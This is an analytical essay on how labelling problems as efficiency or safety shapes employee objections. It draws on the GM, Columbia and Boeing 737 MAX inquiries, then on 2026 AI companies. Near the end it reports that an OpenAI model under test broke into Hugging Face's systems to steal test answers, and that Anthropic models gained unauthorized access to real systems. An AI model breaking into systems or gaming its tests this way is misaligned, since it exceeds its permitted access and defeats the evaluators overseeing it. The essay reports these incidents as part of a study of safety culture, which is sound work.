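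She could make a cost argument:

> If we drop the long-conversation test and a customer finds a failure we missed, we may have to withdraw the model, which would cost about $40 million.

Or, if the company has made a suitable public commitment, she could point to the breach:

> We promised the public we would test thoroughly for biological risks before every release. People rely on that promise, and dropping the long-conversation test would break it. We should either run the test or tell them that our policy has changed.

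No study has compared messages like these, so any prediction is partly a guess.

The moral objection would probably divide colleagues the most. In the surveys, moral language alone did not do especially well with managers, and this message does not mention the company's values. Some colleagues would admire the tester, and others would find her cold or self-righteous, especially if she is junior. But they would all understand what she was afraid of.

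Managers would probably receive the cost argument most politely. The tester would be answering the turnaround memo in its own terms, and both Kate's experience and the experiment with 170 adults suggest that managers would listen. But the manager would then compare the possible $40 million with the certain cost of delay, and the tester could easily lose. She would also find it awkward to bring up the deaths afterwards, because she would seem to be switching arguments after losing the first one.

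The message about the commitment seems most likely to change the decision. It combines moral language with a value the company has already endorsed, a combination that did best in the surveys. A manager who ignored it would knowingly be breaking a promise, and might expect to feel guilty. It also puts the burden of proof back on the people who want the cut, because they would have to explain why the promise no longer applies. The tester would be holding the company to its own standard, so colleagues may be less inclined to see her as imposing hers, though some would still feel accused.

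An objection that cites the company's own commitment is limited by what the company has promised. If the commitment promises only to test for biological risks, the manager can reply that the remaining tests do that. The company can also rewrite the commitment. And if the tester cites the commitment without explaining whom it protects, she is making a compliance argument, which Mayer and colleagues did not test.

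She could add the cost estimate to this message, since some managers will want one, but she should state that it covers only the company's losses. Otherwise the manager may forward the $40 million figure to the finance team without the sentence about the promise, and the team will reasonably assume the figure covers everything at stake.

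## Accident investigations: General Motors, Columbia and Boeing

After a disaster, investigators can obtain memos and emails that companies rarely show to outsiders. People wrote most of these before they knew the outcome, so the documents can show what staff called a hazard at the time, who objected and how managers answered.

Three inquiries had unusually good access to documents and witnesses. In *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), the lawyer Anton Valukas examined why General Motors (GM) took more than ten years to recall cars with a dangerous ignition switch. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents, he told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014). For *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board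 examined more than 30,000 documents and held over 200 formal interviews. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

Two of the inquiries had sponsors with a stake in the result. GM commissioned Valukas's report, and the committee's Democratic staff wrote the one on Boeing. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, dismissed Valukas's report as an "elaborate whitewash" in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014).

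### General Motors: stalling as an inconvenience

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt turned too easily. GM's specification called for a torque (turning force) of 20 newton-centimeters, give or take 5. In 2002 the supplier reported values as low as 9.5, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014), but the GM engineer responsible, Raymond DeGiorgio, approved the switch. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn the key from Run to Accessory while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, and the power steering, power brakes and airbags stopped working. The engineers who investigated the stalls did not realize that the airbags were disabled.

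GM started producing the Cobalt in 2004 and heard about stalls almost immediately. The program's quality manager, Joseph Taylor, experienced one himself, but he and others saw stalling as a matter of convenience. In November 2004 GM staff opened a formal report on the stalls and marked them as a non-safety issue. People at GM generally reasoned that drivers could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road.

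How GM engineers classified a problem determined whether cost mattered. Employees told Valukas that they had heard two messages from the company: "when safety is at issue, cost is irrelevant" and "cost is everything". An engineer could follow both by first deciding whether a problem concerned safety. Once engineers had classed stalling as "customer convenience", Valukas wrote, "cost considerations that would otherwise have been immaterial became part of their calculus". Jennings and Trautman quote this passage in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, along with his finding that engineers rejected several repairs because there was "no acceptable business case".

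At least one of these repairs was cheap. The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014) reports that GM rejected one change in 2005, then made it in 2007 for less than a dollar per car plus $400,000 for retooling. The total for the 619,122 cars in the first recall would have been about $1 million at most. In 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle criminal charges. An engineer who thought the repair would only spare customers some annoyance had no reason to compare those two sums.

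GM's accounting rules probably made matters worse by discouraging the Cobalt's team from improving the switch. If a car's team wanted a change that affected other models, it also became responsible for the cost in those models, and GM had designed the switch to be shared across models. On March 1, 2005, engineers presented two "Best Solutions" to the Vehicle and Process Integration Review committee, and neither involved improving the switch itself.

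That committee could have discovered the danger. It brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the car so that they would recognize when a problem in one part affected another. But they had come to discuss solutions to an inconvenience, and nobody recognized that turning the key to Accessory also disabled the airbags. Valukas complained that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could hardly tell who had decided anything, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014).

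The classification also affected how quickly GM had to act. The *Consent Order* (2014), GM's settlement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US auto safety regulator, states that the law requires a carmaker to notify the agency within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety. A convenience problem has no such deadline. In 2005 GM only wrote to dealers, telling them to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings.

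Senior managers heard about the problem in the same terms. In 2009, GM's chief executive may have seen a presentation that included a slide about a new key design. According to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling*, the slide covered only savings on warranty repairs and did not mention accidents, deaths or airbag failures. People had already died by then, but an executive could have read the slide carefully and found no safety problem to object to.

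### Words GM told its staff to avoid

GM's first notice to dealers, in February 2005, warned of a potential "stall". An early draft of the December bulletin used the same word, but GM's product investigators removed it. The version GM sent to dealers and NHTSA warned only that a driver might "inadvertently turn off the ignition". The quality manager who drafted the bulletin told Valukas that "stall" was a "hot" word, which GM generally avoided in bulletins because it might suggest the car needed a recall.

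This was probably not ethical fading by the editors, since someone who deletes a word because it suggests danger has at least noticed that other people would see a danger. But the edit could keep dealers and regulators from seeing the danger.

In January 2008 GM trained engineers who worked on car interiors to write this way. The slides, which NHTSA attached to its consent order, list "judgment words" to avoid in reports and presentations. Some are lurid, such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", and the list even includes "Challenger". But it also includes "dangerous", "serious" and "safety". The trainers suggested replacements for some of the words:

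| Word to avoid | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Defect | Does not perform to design |
| Bad | Below specification |

The words "defect" and "safety" also matter in recall law. An engineer who writes that a part "does not perform to design" avoids recording the conclusion that would start the five-day deadline.

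Some of the trainers' advice was sensible. They asked for facts, warned against a casual tone when describing a serious risk and told engineers to make sure somebody dealt with the risks they identified. They preferred a driver's report that the wipers ran for three or four seconds and then quit for seven or eight minutes to one that said "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen". But they also listed "Dangerous... almost caused accident" as an unhelpful comment. By GM's count, 34 percent of the safety-related comments that drivers of company cars made over ten weeks contained "inappropriate language" of this sort.

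A vocabulary rule is a form of framing that affects more decisions than a single memo. The manager who writes the turnaround memo frames one decision, and a tester can reply that the plan is dangerous. Under a rule like GM's, she would have to avoid the word "dangerous" in every report. She could still describe what the model did in a test, but she would find it hard to write down what she concluded from it. The rule would also officially support the unspoken belief that nobody should raise a concern without solid data.

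The training took place more than three years after engineers misclassified the stalls, so it cannot explain why they did. It might have affected the later investigation of crashes. GM had posted the writing guidelines on its product investigators' website, so they were not only for people who designed interiors. It is unclear whether the guidelines made any investigator more cautious. In the 2014 settlement, GM agreed to disavow statements of this kind in its training.

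### Who saw the danger at GM

Valukas concluded that the engineers who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to Accessory would disable the airbags. If so, most of them had no safety concern to withhold.

There is evidence against this innocent reading. In a letter to Valukas, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) pointed out that a GM committee had approved a safety recall in May 2004 because some Oldsmobile Bravadas and GMC Envoys could stall. NHTSA had surveyed 76 owners of these models, and all of them considered stalling a safety hazard. That same month, GM staged a demonstration to persuade the agency that drivers could control a stalled car. So the company had argued that stalling was not a safety issue in itself.

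The engineers working on the Cobalt may not have known about the recall, and GM's arguments to the regulator may even have convinced them that stalls were harmless. Representative Diana DeGette complained at a 2014 hearing that Valukas had not fully explained why GM did not consider stalling a safety issue (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, published 2016).

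Some employees did see the danger. In 2005 one of them was driving a similar GM car at 45 miles per hour when the car hit a pothole and shut off. The employee emailed several engineers and managers, "I think this is a serious safety problem", and added, "I'm thinking big recall". GM issued no recall that year.

Business professor Erik Gordon told PBS that another employee, Steven Oakley, sometimes used hot words such as "stall" to get his superiors' attention. But Oakley was reluctant to push safety issues because he believed that GM had forced out his predecessor for doing so. Other employees told Valukas's team of a general reluctance to raise concerns, sometimes because doing so might delay a new car, and a few mentioned fear of retaliation. A more candid label for the stalls would not have removed these fears.

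The label also explains less about what happened after 2007. By then GM staff were looking into crashes in which the Cobalt's airbags had failed to deploy, which was clearly a safety problem rather than an inconvenience. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper and researchers at Indiana University linked such failures to the ignition switch. Valukas found no sense of urgency at GM, even though by 2011 its own staff knew that the switch might be to blame and an outside lawyer had warned that the company could face punitive damages for its delay.

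One reason for the delay was that DeGiorgio had approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number, and later told investigators that he had never changed the switch. The investigators could not understand why older cars had so many more of these accidents than newer ones. In 2013 an expert working for a victim's family took two switches apart and found the difference, but GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt, so calling a problem a safety problem was evidently not enough to get it fixed.

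### Columbia: foam strikes as a maintenance problem

In January 2003, 81.7 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing, making a hole in the wing's heat protection. During the return to Earth on February 1, hot air entered the wing and melted its structure, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered NASA's management practices "as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

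Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, although NASA's original design requirements did not allow it. The shuttles had always returned, and technicians had repaired the damaged tiles. NASA gradually came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem that might delay the next launch. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank dented one of the shuttle Atlantis's boosters. Managers did not classify this as an in-flight anomaly. That classification would have put more pressure on them to resolve the problem before flying again.

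Engineers noticed the foam strike on Columbia the day after launch, but their pictures were too poor to show the damage. NASA staff made three separate requests for better images, which the military could have taken while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers asked whether anyone had a formal requirement for the images, found none and ended the effort. The engineers needed the images to prove that the damage was serious, but they could not get them without that proof. The turnaround memo puts a tester in much the same position.

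Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the damage assessment, then wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later explained that he had not wanted to bypass his superiors. Rocha had recognized the danger and politely asked for images, but after managers turned him down, he did not object more bluntly.

The engineers had to estimate the damage without the images. They reported that it probably would not endanger the shuttle, and managers concluded that the main consequence might be extra repair work before its next flight. The maintenance frame probably influenced the managers more than it did the engineers. The managers did not treat the missing information as a danger in itself, although the engineers were using a model built for much smaller pieces of debris.

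Nobody knows whether images would have saved the crew. The Board examined whether the astronauts could have repaired the wing or been rescued by a second shuttle, and either attempt would have been extremely risky.

### Boeing: a new function as an addition to an old one

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled in some situations.

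The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says Boeing employees planned to downplay MCAS. In minutes from a 2013 meeting, the employees noted that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system and using the name MCAS only within the company. A Boeing employee whose job was to review the design on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed.

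Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without practicing in a simulator, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required simulator sessions. Boeing later got the FAA's approval to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and many pilots learned of the system only after the first crash.

People inside Boeing raised concerns despite the framing. In 2015 an engineer asked whether a fault in one sensor could mislead MCAS, as later happened. Boeing rejected a cockpit light that would warn pilots when MCAS was not working. Another engineer complained that managers had repeatedly turned down a backup system for checking airspeed readings because of its cost and the pilot training it might require. AirInsight (2020) summarizes the committee's conclusion that Boeing either dismissed internal concerns about MCAS or addressed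 them inadequately.

An objection stated explicitly in terms of safety also failed. In June 2018, a manager at the factory that built the MAX warned that exhausted workers under schedule pressure could make dangerous mistakes, and he recommended stopping the production line. Boeing kept it running. Investigators have not shown that factory errors caused either crash, so this example is evidence only of how Boeing responded to warnings.

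Of the three cases, Boeing's minutes are the clearest evidence that people chose a frame for its effect. The employees expected the description to influence what regulators would require, and they had a strong commercial incentive to predict this correctly. But they meant the description for people outside the company. FAA staff who believed they were reviewing an addition to a familiar system had less reason to look closely at it. The turnaround memo might affect a tester in a similar way.

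### Where objections failed

The three cases failed at different steps between noticing a problem and getting a response.

| Case | Noticing | Speaking | Being heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | Most engineers missed the link between stalls and airbags | Some employees held back | An email predicting a recall did not lead to one |
| Columbia | Engineers saw a possible danger, while managers had got used to foam strikes | Engineers asked for images, but Rocha did not send his bluntest objection | Managers turned down the requests |
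| Boeing 737 MAX | Some engineers saw weaknesses, while regulators and pilots lacked information | Engineers and a factory manager raised concerns | Managers rejected proposals because of cost and training |

Only the GM case, in 2004 and 2005, comes close to fitting the idea that an efficiency frame keeps staff from seeing a danger. But GM's engineers also lacked a crucial fact about how their own cars worked. Labelling the problem a safety issue might have led them to look for that fact, though they might also have asked and got a wrong answer.

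At NASA and Boeing, people objected but managers did not act. Both organizations later gave engineers ways around program managers, which suggests that they too saw managers' failure to listen as a large part of the problem. Framing could still have contributed, because a manager who thinks of foam as a maintenance problem will see a request for images as an unnecessary complication. But if a company whose managers ignore objections only reworded its memos to staff, it would get more objections without making managers act on them.

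### Whether the labels caused the failures

The employee who hit the pothole saw the danger of stalling before GM had connected the switch to any deaths, and so did the 76 owners whom NHTSA surveyed about other models. Their judgments are better evidence that the danger was obvious than the reactions of people who know about the deaths. Such people will find "customer convenience" an absurd description of a car that stalls in traffic, but this is partly hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to predict than it really was.

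But investigators searched GM's files knowing what they were looking for. The files presumably also contain emails predicting recalls over problems that never hurt anyone. A manager in 2005 could not tell which of these warnings would prove correct.

Another problem is that investigators study decisions that ended badly. Suppose a company makes 1,000 risky decisions and labels 900 of them as matters of efficiency and 100 as matters of safety. If 1 percent of each kind end in disaster, nine of the ten disasters will follow decisions labeled as efficiency, even though the label made no difference. An investigator who looked only at the ten disasters might easily blame the label. To find out whether it mattered, the investigator would also need to examine the 990 decisions that caused no disaster.

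Studying only accidents can also hide a real effect of framing. If calling a problem a safety issue leads staff to object and managers to fix it, there is no accident and usually no inquiry. Outsiders are therefore least likely to hear about the cases in which better framing worked.

GM's handling of stalls offers a rough comparison that avoids part of this problem, because the company was the same and the hazard was similar. In 2004 GM treated stalling in the Bravada and Envoy as a safety defect and recalled them, but it treated stalling in the Cobalt as an inconvenience and did not recall that car until 2014. However, NHTSA had been investigating the Bravada and Envoy since January 2003 and was preparing to ask for a recall. This pressure probably explains both the safety label and the recall. The fault in those models could also leave the driver unable to restart the engine, which made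 it easier to see as dangerous.

Cost and schedule pressure could also have produced both the efficiency labels and the silence. GM was cutting engineering jobs in the 2000s, and keeping projects on time had become a top priority. Shuttle managers had a screensaver that counted down to a deadline for the International Space Station, and Boeing's 737 MAX program had a countdown clock. Under such pressure, managers may describe problems in whatever way makes them cheapest to handle, and employees may keep quiet because they know nobody wants a delay.

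Accounts differ on how much cost mattered at GM. According to Fortune's *GM fires 15 workers following internal recall probe* (2014), chief executive Mary Barra emphasized the finding that no employee had traded safety against cost. Valukas was more cautious, writing in his report that when a company cuts costs, "we cannot assume that safety was immune". Jennings and Trautman argue that cost pressure can lead people to underestimate a risk without consciously choosing between money and safety.

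Cost pressure may also have worked partly through the convenience label. If GM's engineers believed that cost was irrelevant to safety problems, as employees told Valukas, cost could count against repairing the Cobalt only because they had classed the stalls as a convenience problem. A safety label in 2004 would have removed that obstacle. But employees described this belief to lawyers investigating deaths, when they had a strong reason to say that safety came first. And if the convenience label appealed to engineers because it saved money, telling them to use franker words would have changed little. Somebody without responsibility for the budget would instead have had to decide whether a stalling car was a safety problem.

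## Testing, release and safety commitments at technology companies

General Motors let the people responsible for a car's budget judge whether the car's stalling was a safety problem. In 2025, Meta deliberately gave its product teams a similar power. Some current and former staff objected, mostly anonymously. In 2026, several employees at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized their companies under their own names.

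Outsiders know less about these cases than about the three disasters. Most of the evidence consists of leaked documents, company statements, social media posts and anonymous interviews, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

### Meta: "instant" decisions about risk

For years, reviewers at Meta had to approve new features before the company could send them to billions of users. They asked whether a feature could, for example, violate privacy, harm children or help falsehoods spread. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) uses internal documents to describe a plan to automate up to 90 percent of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would identify the risks and set requirements. The team would then check for itself that it had met those requirements. People would still review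 some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but not by default.

Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, described the change to staff in a March post on an internal message board. He wrote that Meta was "empowering product teams" and wanted to "simplify decision-making". These phrases frame the change as a matter of efficiency and leave out what the reviewers had been catching.

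Some current and former Meta employees saw the danger anyway. A current employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible given the intention of why we exist". A former executive said that launching more products with less scrutiny and opposition would create higher risks. Another former employee thought the plan would be self-defeating, because outsiders examine every new Meta product and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously.

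All three spoke anonymously. The two former employees said they feared retaliation, and the current one was not authorized to talk about internal operations. The critic who gave his name, Zvika Krieger, had been Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022. Fear therefore seems to have had more effect than the wording on how these people objected. But reporters look for worried people, so the article cannot show how many of their colleagues read Protti's post and saw only a simpler process. It is also unclear whether the critics had raised their concerns with managers first. Meta went ahead, and the rollout sped up in April and May.

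Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. The internal documents show that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. The reply and the documents do not necessarily conflict, since a small change to a feature for teenagers may be low-risk. But under the new process, the product team usually decides whether it is, using a questionnaire.

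The old system may well have wasted time. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, said that automation could reduce duplicated work, though people would still need to check the results. Krieger also saw room for streamlining, but he worried that most product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking that missed significant risks.

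Meta's change could reduce objections even if Protti's wording persuaded nobody, because reviewers cannot object to features they never see. In the formula for the three steps from problem to response, their chance of noticing a problem with those features drops to zero.

Audits can restore some of that chance, depending on how many decisions the auditors check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta automates 900 of 1,000 reviews and the system wrongly clears nine dangerous features. If auditors check a random 5 percent of the automated decisions, they have only about a 37 percent chance of checking any of the nine. They would do better to focus on features that affect children, for example, than to choose at random.

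One part of the plan could help researchers find out whether the missing objections would have prevented harm. According to an internal announcement, Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and user data in the European Union, where the law requires stricter oversight of online platforms. If reviewers there stopped or changed a feature that the automated system had cleared elsewhere, researchers could check whether the feature caused harm in the other countries.

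### OpenAI: release decisions and a safety threshold

Green (2021) writes in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that executives can prevent engineers from understanding the full scope of their work, which limits dissent about controversial projects. He adds that when engineers do find out and protest, they often resign or are replaced while the company carries on.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that chief executive Sam Altman gave the board no advance notice of the launch of ChatGPT and misled it about the company's safety standards, according to a report in Fortune (Lazzaro, 2024). Toner had voted to remove Altman in 2023, so she had a stake in how people saw the dispute. If she is right, the framing of the launch could not have affected whether the board objected beforehand, because the board did not know about it.

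In 2026 OpenAI was more open about its release decisions and under more outside pressure. *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati) reports that Altman told staff in a question-and-answer session that the US government had asked the company to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6 over security concerns.

In August OpenAI paused parts of its work on a stronger model, Astra. It said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in the company's preparedness framework, its internal rules on dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) described the pause as possibly the first time a leading AI company had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

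The words "could not rule out" meant that the people who wanted to proceed had the burden of proof, whereas NASA's managers had placed it on the engineers when turning down requests for images of Columbia.

But OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, so the open questions were when and how. On September 1 it announced that the model had reached the critical threshold. It still planned a broad release but would at first limit the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That may have been a sensible compromise, since most users do not need those abilities. But a tester who thought a critical rating should rule out a broad release would have lost that argument even after proving that the model met the threshold.

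OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports the company's explanation that most of the document dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Rules written for hypothetical systems probably need revision, but a company that revises a threshold just as its models reach it may weaken the rule when staff most need to cite it. It is unclear whether safety staff asked for the Astra pause or whether any of them objected to the release.

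### Anthropic: a pledge removed

Anthropic revised its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that the company has removed a pledge to halt the development of its models if it fails to control their risks. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, attributes the February revision to competitive pressure. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a wider pattern, in which executives fear that restraint will lose them the lead.

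A pledge like this one gives safety staff something to cite. Of the three messages the tester might send about the long-conversation test, the one that cited a public commitment seemed most likely to change the decision. At a company that has pledged to stop when it cannot control a risk, she only has to show that it cannot control this one. Without the pledge, she also has to persuade managers that stopping is worth losing ground to competitors.

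Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since given a looser assurance. He wrote in a November essay that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). To hold the company to this, a tester would have to convince its leaders that nobody can build AI safely, which is much harder than showing that one model has a dangerous flaw.

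There is little public evidence of how Anthropic's staff reacted to the revision. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned that month, writing in a letter quoted by CNN (2026) that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not give a reason for leaving, so his departure is weak evidence of opposition to the new policy. Anthropic said that it was grateful for his work. It also noted that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards, though this does not settle whether he was right.

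Safety checks that focus on release may also miss much of the risk. In August Anthropic described an unreleased system, "Model 2", that its staff used heavily for coding and other work. The company told Axios that training many exploratory models it does not intend to release is part of its "standard R&D process" (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). If a company tests for danger mainly before a release, calling a model exploratory could mean that nobody has to approve its use. Anthropic discussed Model 2 in a published risk report, but smaller companies that also separate exploratory models from those meant for release may not publish anything.

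### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he was not safety staff in the usual sense. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his view that "Neither company is acting responsibly".

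Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that staff at Anthropic understand the risks well, but are racing to be the first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because they think no rival would be as responsible. This is the judgment of one person who had fallen out with both employers, and OpenAI's staff might well dispute it.

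Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what he had written. Evan Hubinger leads its alignment science, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. He put the risk that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that more senior employees are more worried.

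If Marks is right, ethical fading explains very little at Anthropic, because the people with the most power are also the most aware of the danger. They can argue that continuing is safer because a more careless company would otherwise get there first. This argument may be harder to oppose than the turnaround memo. A tester can answer the memo by pointing out a danger it leaves out. But a manager who says the company must launch quickly to keep the world safe has already mentioned danger, so the tester has to dispute a forecast about competitors, which is outside her expertise.

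According to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Coxon's protest posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That is far more than an internal memo could reach. Neither company immediately responded to Huamani's requests for comment, though Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Coxon objected to the whole strategy of two companies rather than to a particular test or launch, so his case is weak evidence of how staff respond to the framing of a single decision. Hubinger and Marks are also unusual because they lead teams. In the experiments on moral objection, senior people generally lost less of their colleagues' goodwill when they objected, so a junior tester cannot assume that she would be as safe.

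### Leaders who put safety first

Within nine hours on September 12, a few days after Coxon's posts, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, summarizes their new position as safety over growth, even at a cost. If efficiency language had been keeping staff quiet, they should have found it easier to object once leaders adopted the safety frame themselves.

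Staff still voiced concerns. In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared executives would choose profits over safety.

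Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to release new models at all, or even train them. These debates go well beyond what the turnaround memo allows, as one would expect if a safety frame widens the range of acceptable objections. But the sources were anonymous, and alarmed people have more reason to call a reporter. Two dozen people are also a small part of the workforce, and Anthropic alone employs more than 5,000.

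Both companies replied to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that release is not the only point where safety matters, saying that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might hold back even when this was costly.

Six days later, on November 30, Amodei published a follow-up to his September essay calling for slower AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He explained that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,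 2026). He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The company made a real sacrifice in this decision, which makes its safety framing more credible than a statement of values, though the sacrifice may not have been large enough. Lifland, a forecaster, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. He praised Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but wants AI research paused as soon as possible.

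Safety language can also be mostly for show. Green describes "ethics-washing", in which companies use the language of ethics to defuse criticism without changing what they do, and he cites research in Silicon Valley where looking serious about ethics mattered more than changing a product. OpenAI had paused some work after a security incident, but it gave its staff some reason for suspicion on August 28, when it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. When leaders promise to put safety first, employees can judge such decisions against that promise, and this alone could produce more objections.

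Anthropic had the same difficulty over a longer period. Its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, and it hired many of its early employees from the AI safety community. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson responded that Anthropic remains true to its vision and wants AI companies to compete on safety. A company that recruits people because they worry about AI should expect them to object more than most employees would, however it frames its decisions.

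Nick Reese, a former technology official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested judging AI companies on both speed and safety, as people judge airlines, which have to be on time and avoid crashes (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Managers could frame a single decision this way by reporting the weeks a shorter test would save alongside the dangers it might miss.

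### Frame, incidents or bargaining power

Public objections from AI company employees became much more prominent in the second half of 2026. One possible cause is the way company leaders talked about safety. Others are the alarming incidents that had occurred and the unusual power that top researchers had over their employers. The order of events helps to distinguish these explanations.

| 2026 | Incidents and models | Staff | Leaders |
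|---|---|---|---|
| July | An OpenAI model under test breaks into another company's systems | More than 1,200 employees sign a letter on slowing AI | Altman mentions a "need" to slow down |
| August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is critical | Support for the letter passes 1,300 by early September | OpenAI pauses parts of its work on Astra |
| September | OpenAI confirms the critical rating | Coxon resigns and colleagues endorse his concerns | The four biggest companies endorse slower development |
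| November | Unreleased models become far more powerful | Employees tell Axios that they fear a release | Anthropic announces its training delay |

The September declarations cannot have caused the July letter, which came before them. A security incident is a better explanation. OpenAI was testing a model's hacking ability when the model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Fortune (2026) reports that the incident appears to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the AI companies.

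Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to real systems, and both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added safeguards. The pause was a safety measure because the tests themselves had become dangerous, so a tester who objected to every cut in testing would have been wrong to object to this one.

But staff had been worried long before July. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a report, commissioned by the US government, that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. So the incidents probably turned existing worries into public action more than they created new ones. After July, an employee who warned that a model might escape a test could also point to something that had happened instead of only making a prediction, which satisfies the unspoken rule about solid data.

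Signing the letter was also less risky than openly opposing an employer's decision, because it asked Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that no company could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders also signed, according to a company statement quoted by Fortune (2026), and employees have little to fear from signing a letter that their bosses have signed.

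Some employees could go further because they had bargaining power. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the best AI researchers has driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies mostly let these researchers say what they like on X. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritize safety to keep their best people. Researchers and other employees also say they helped change OpenAI's position on regulation. A company spokesperson acknowledged a lot of internal debate but said OpenAI's policy positions ultimately depend on how quickly its technology is advancing.

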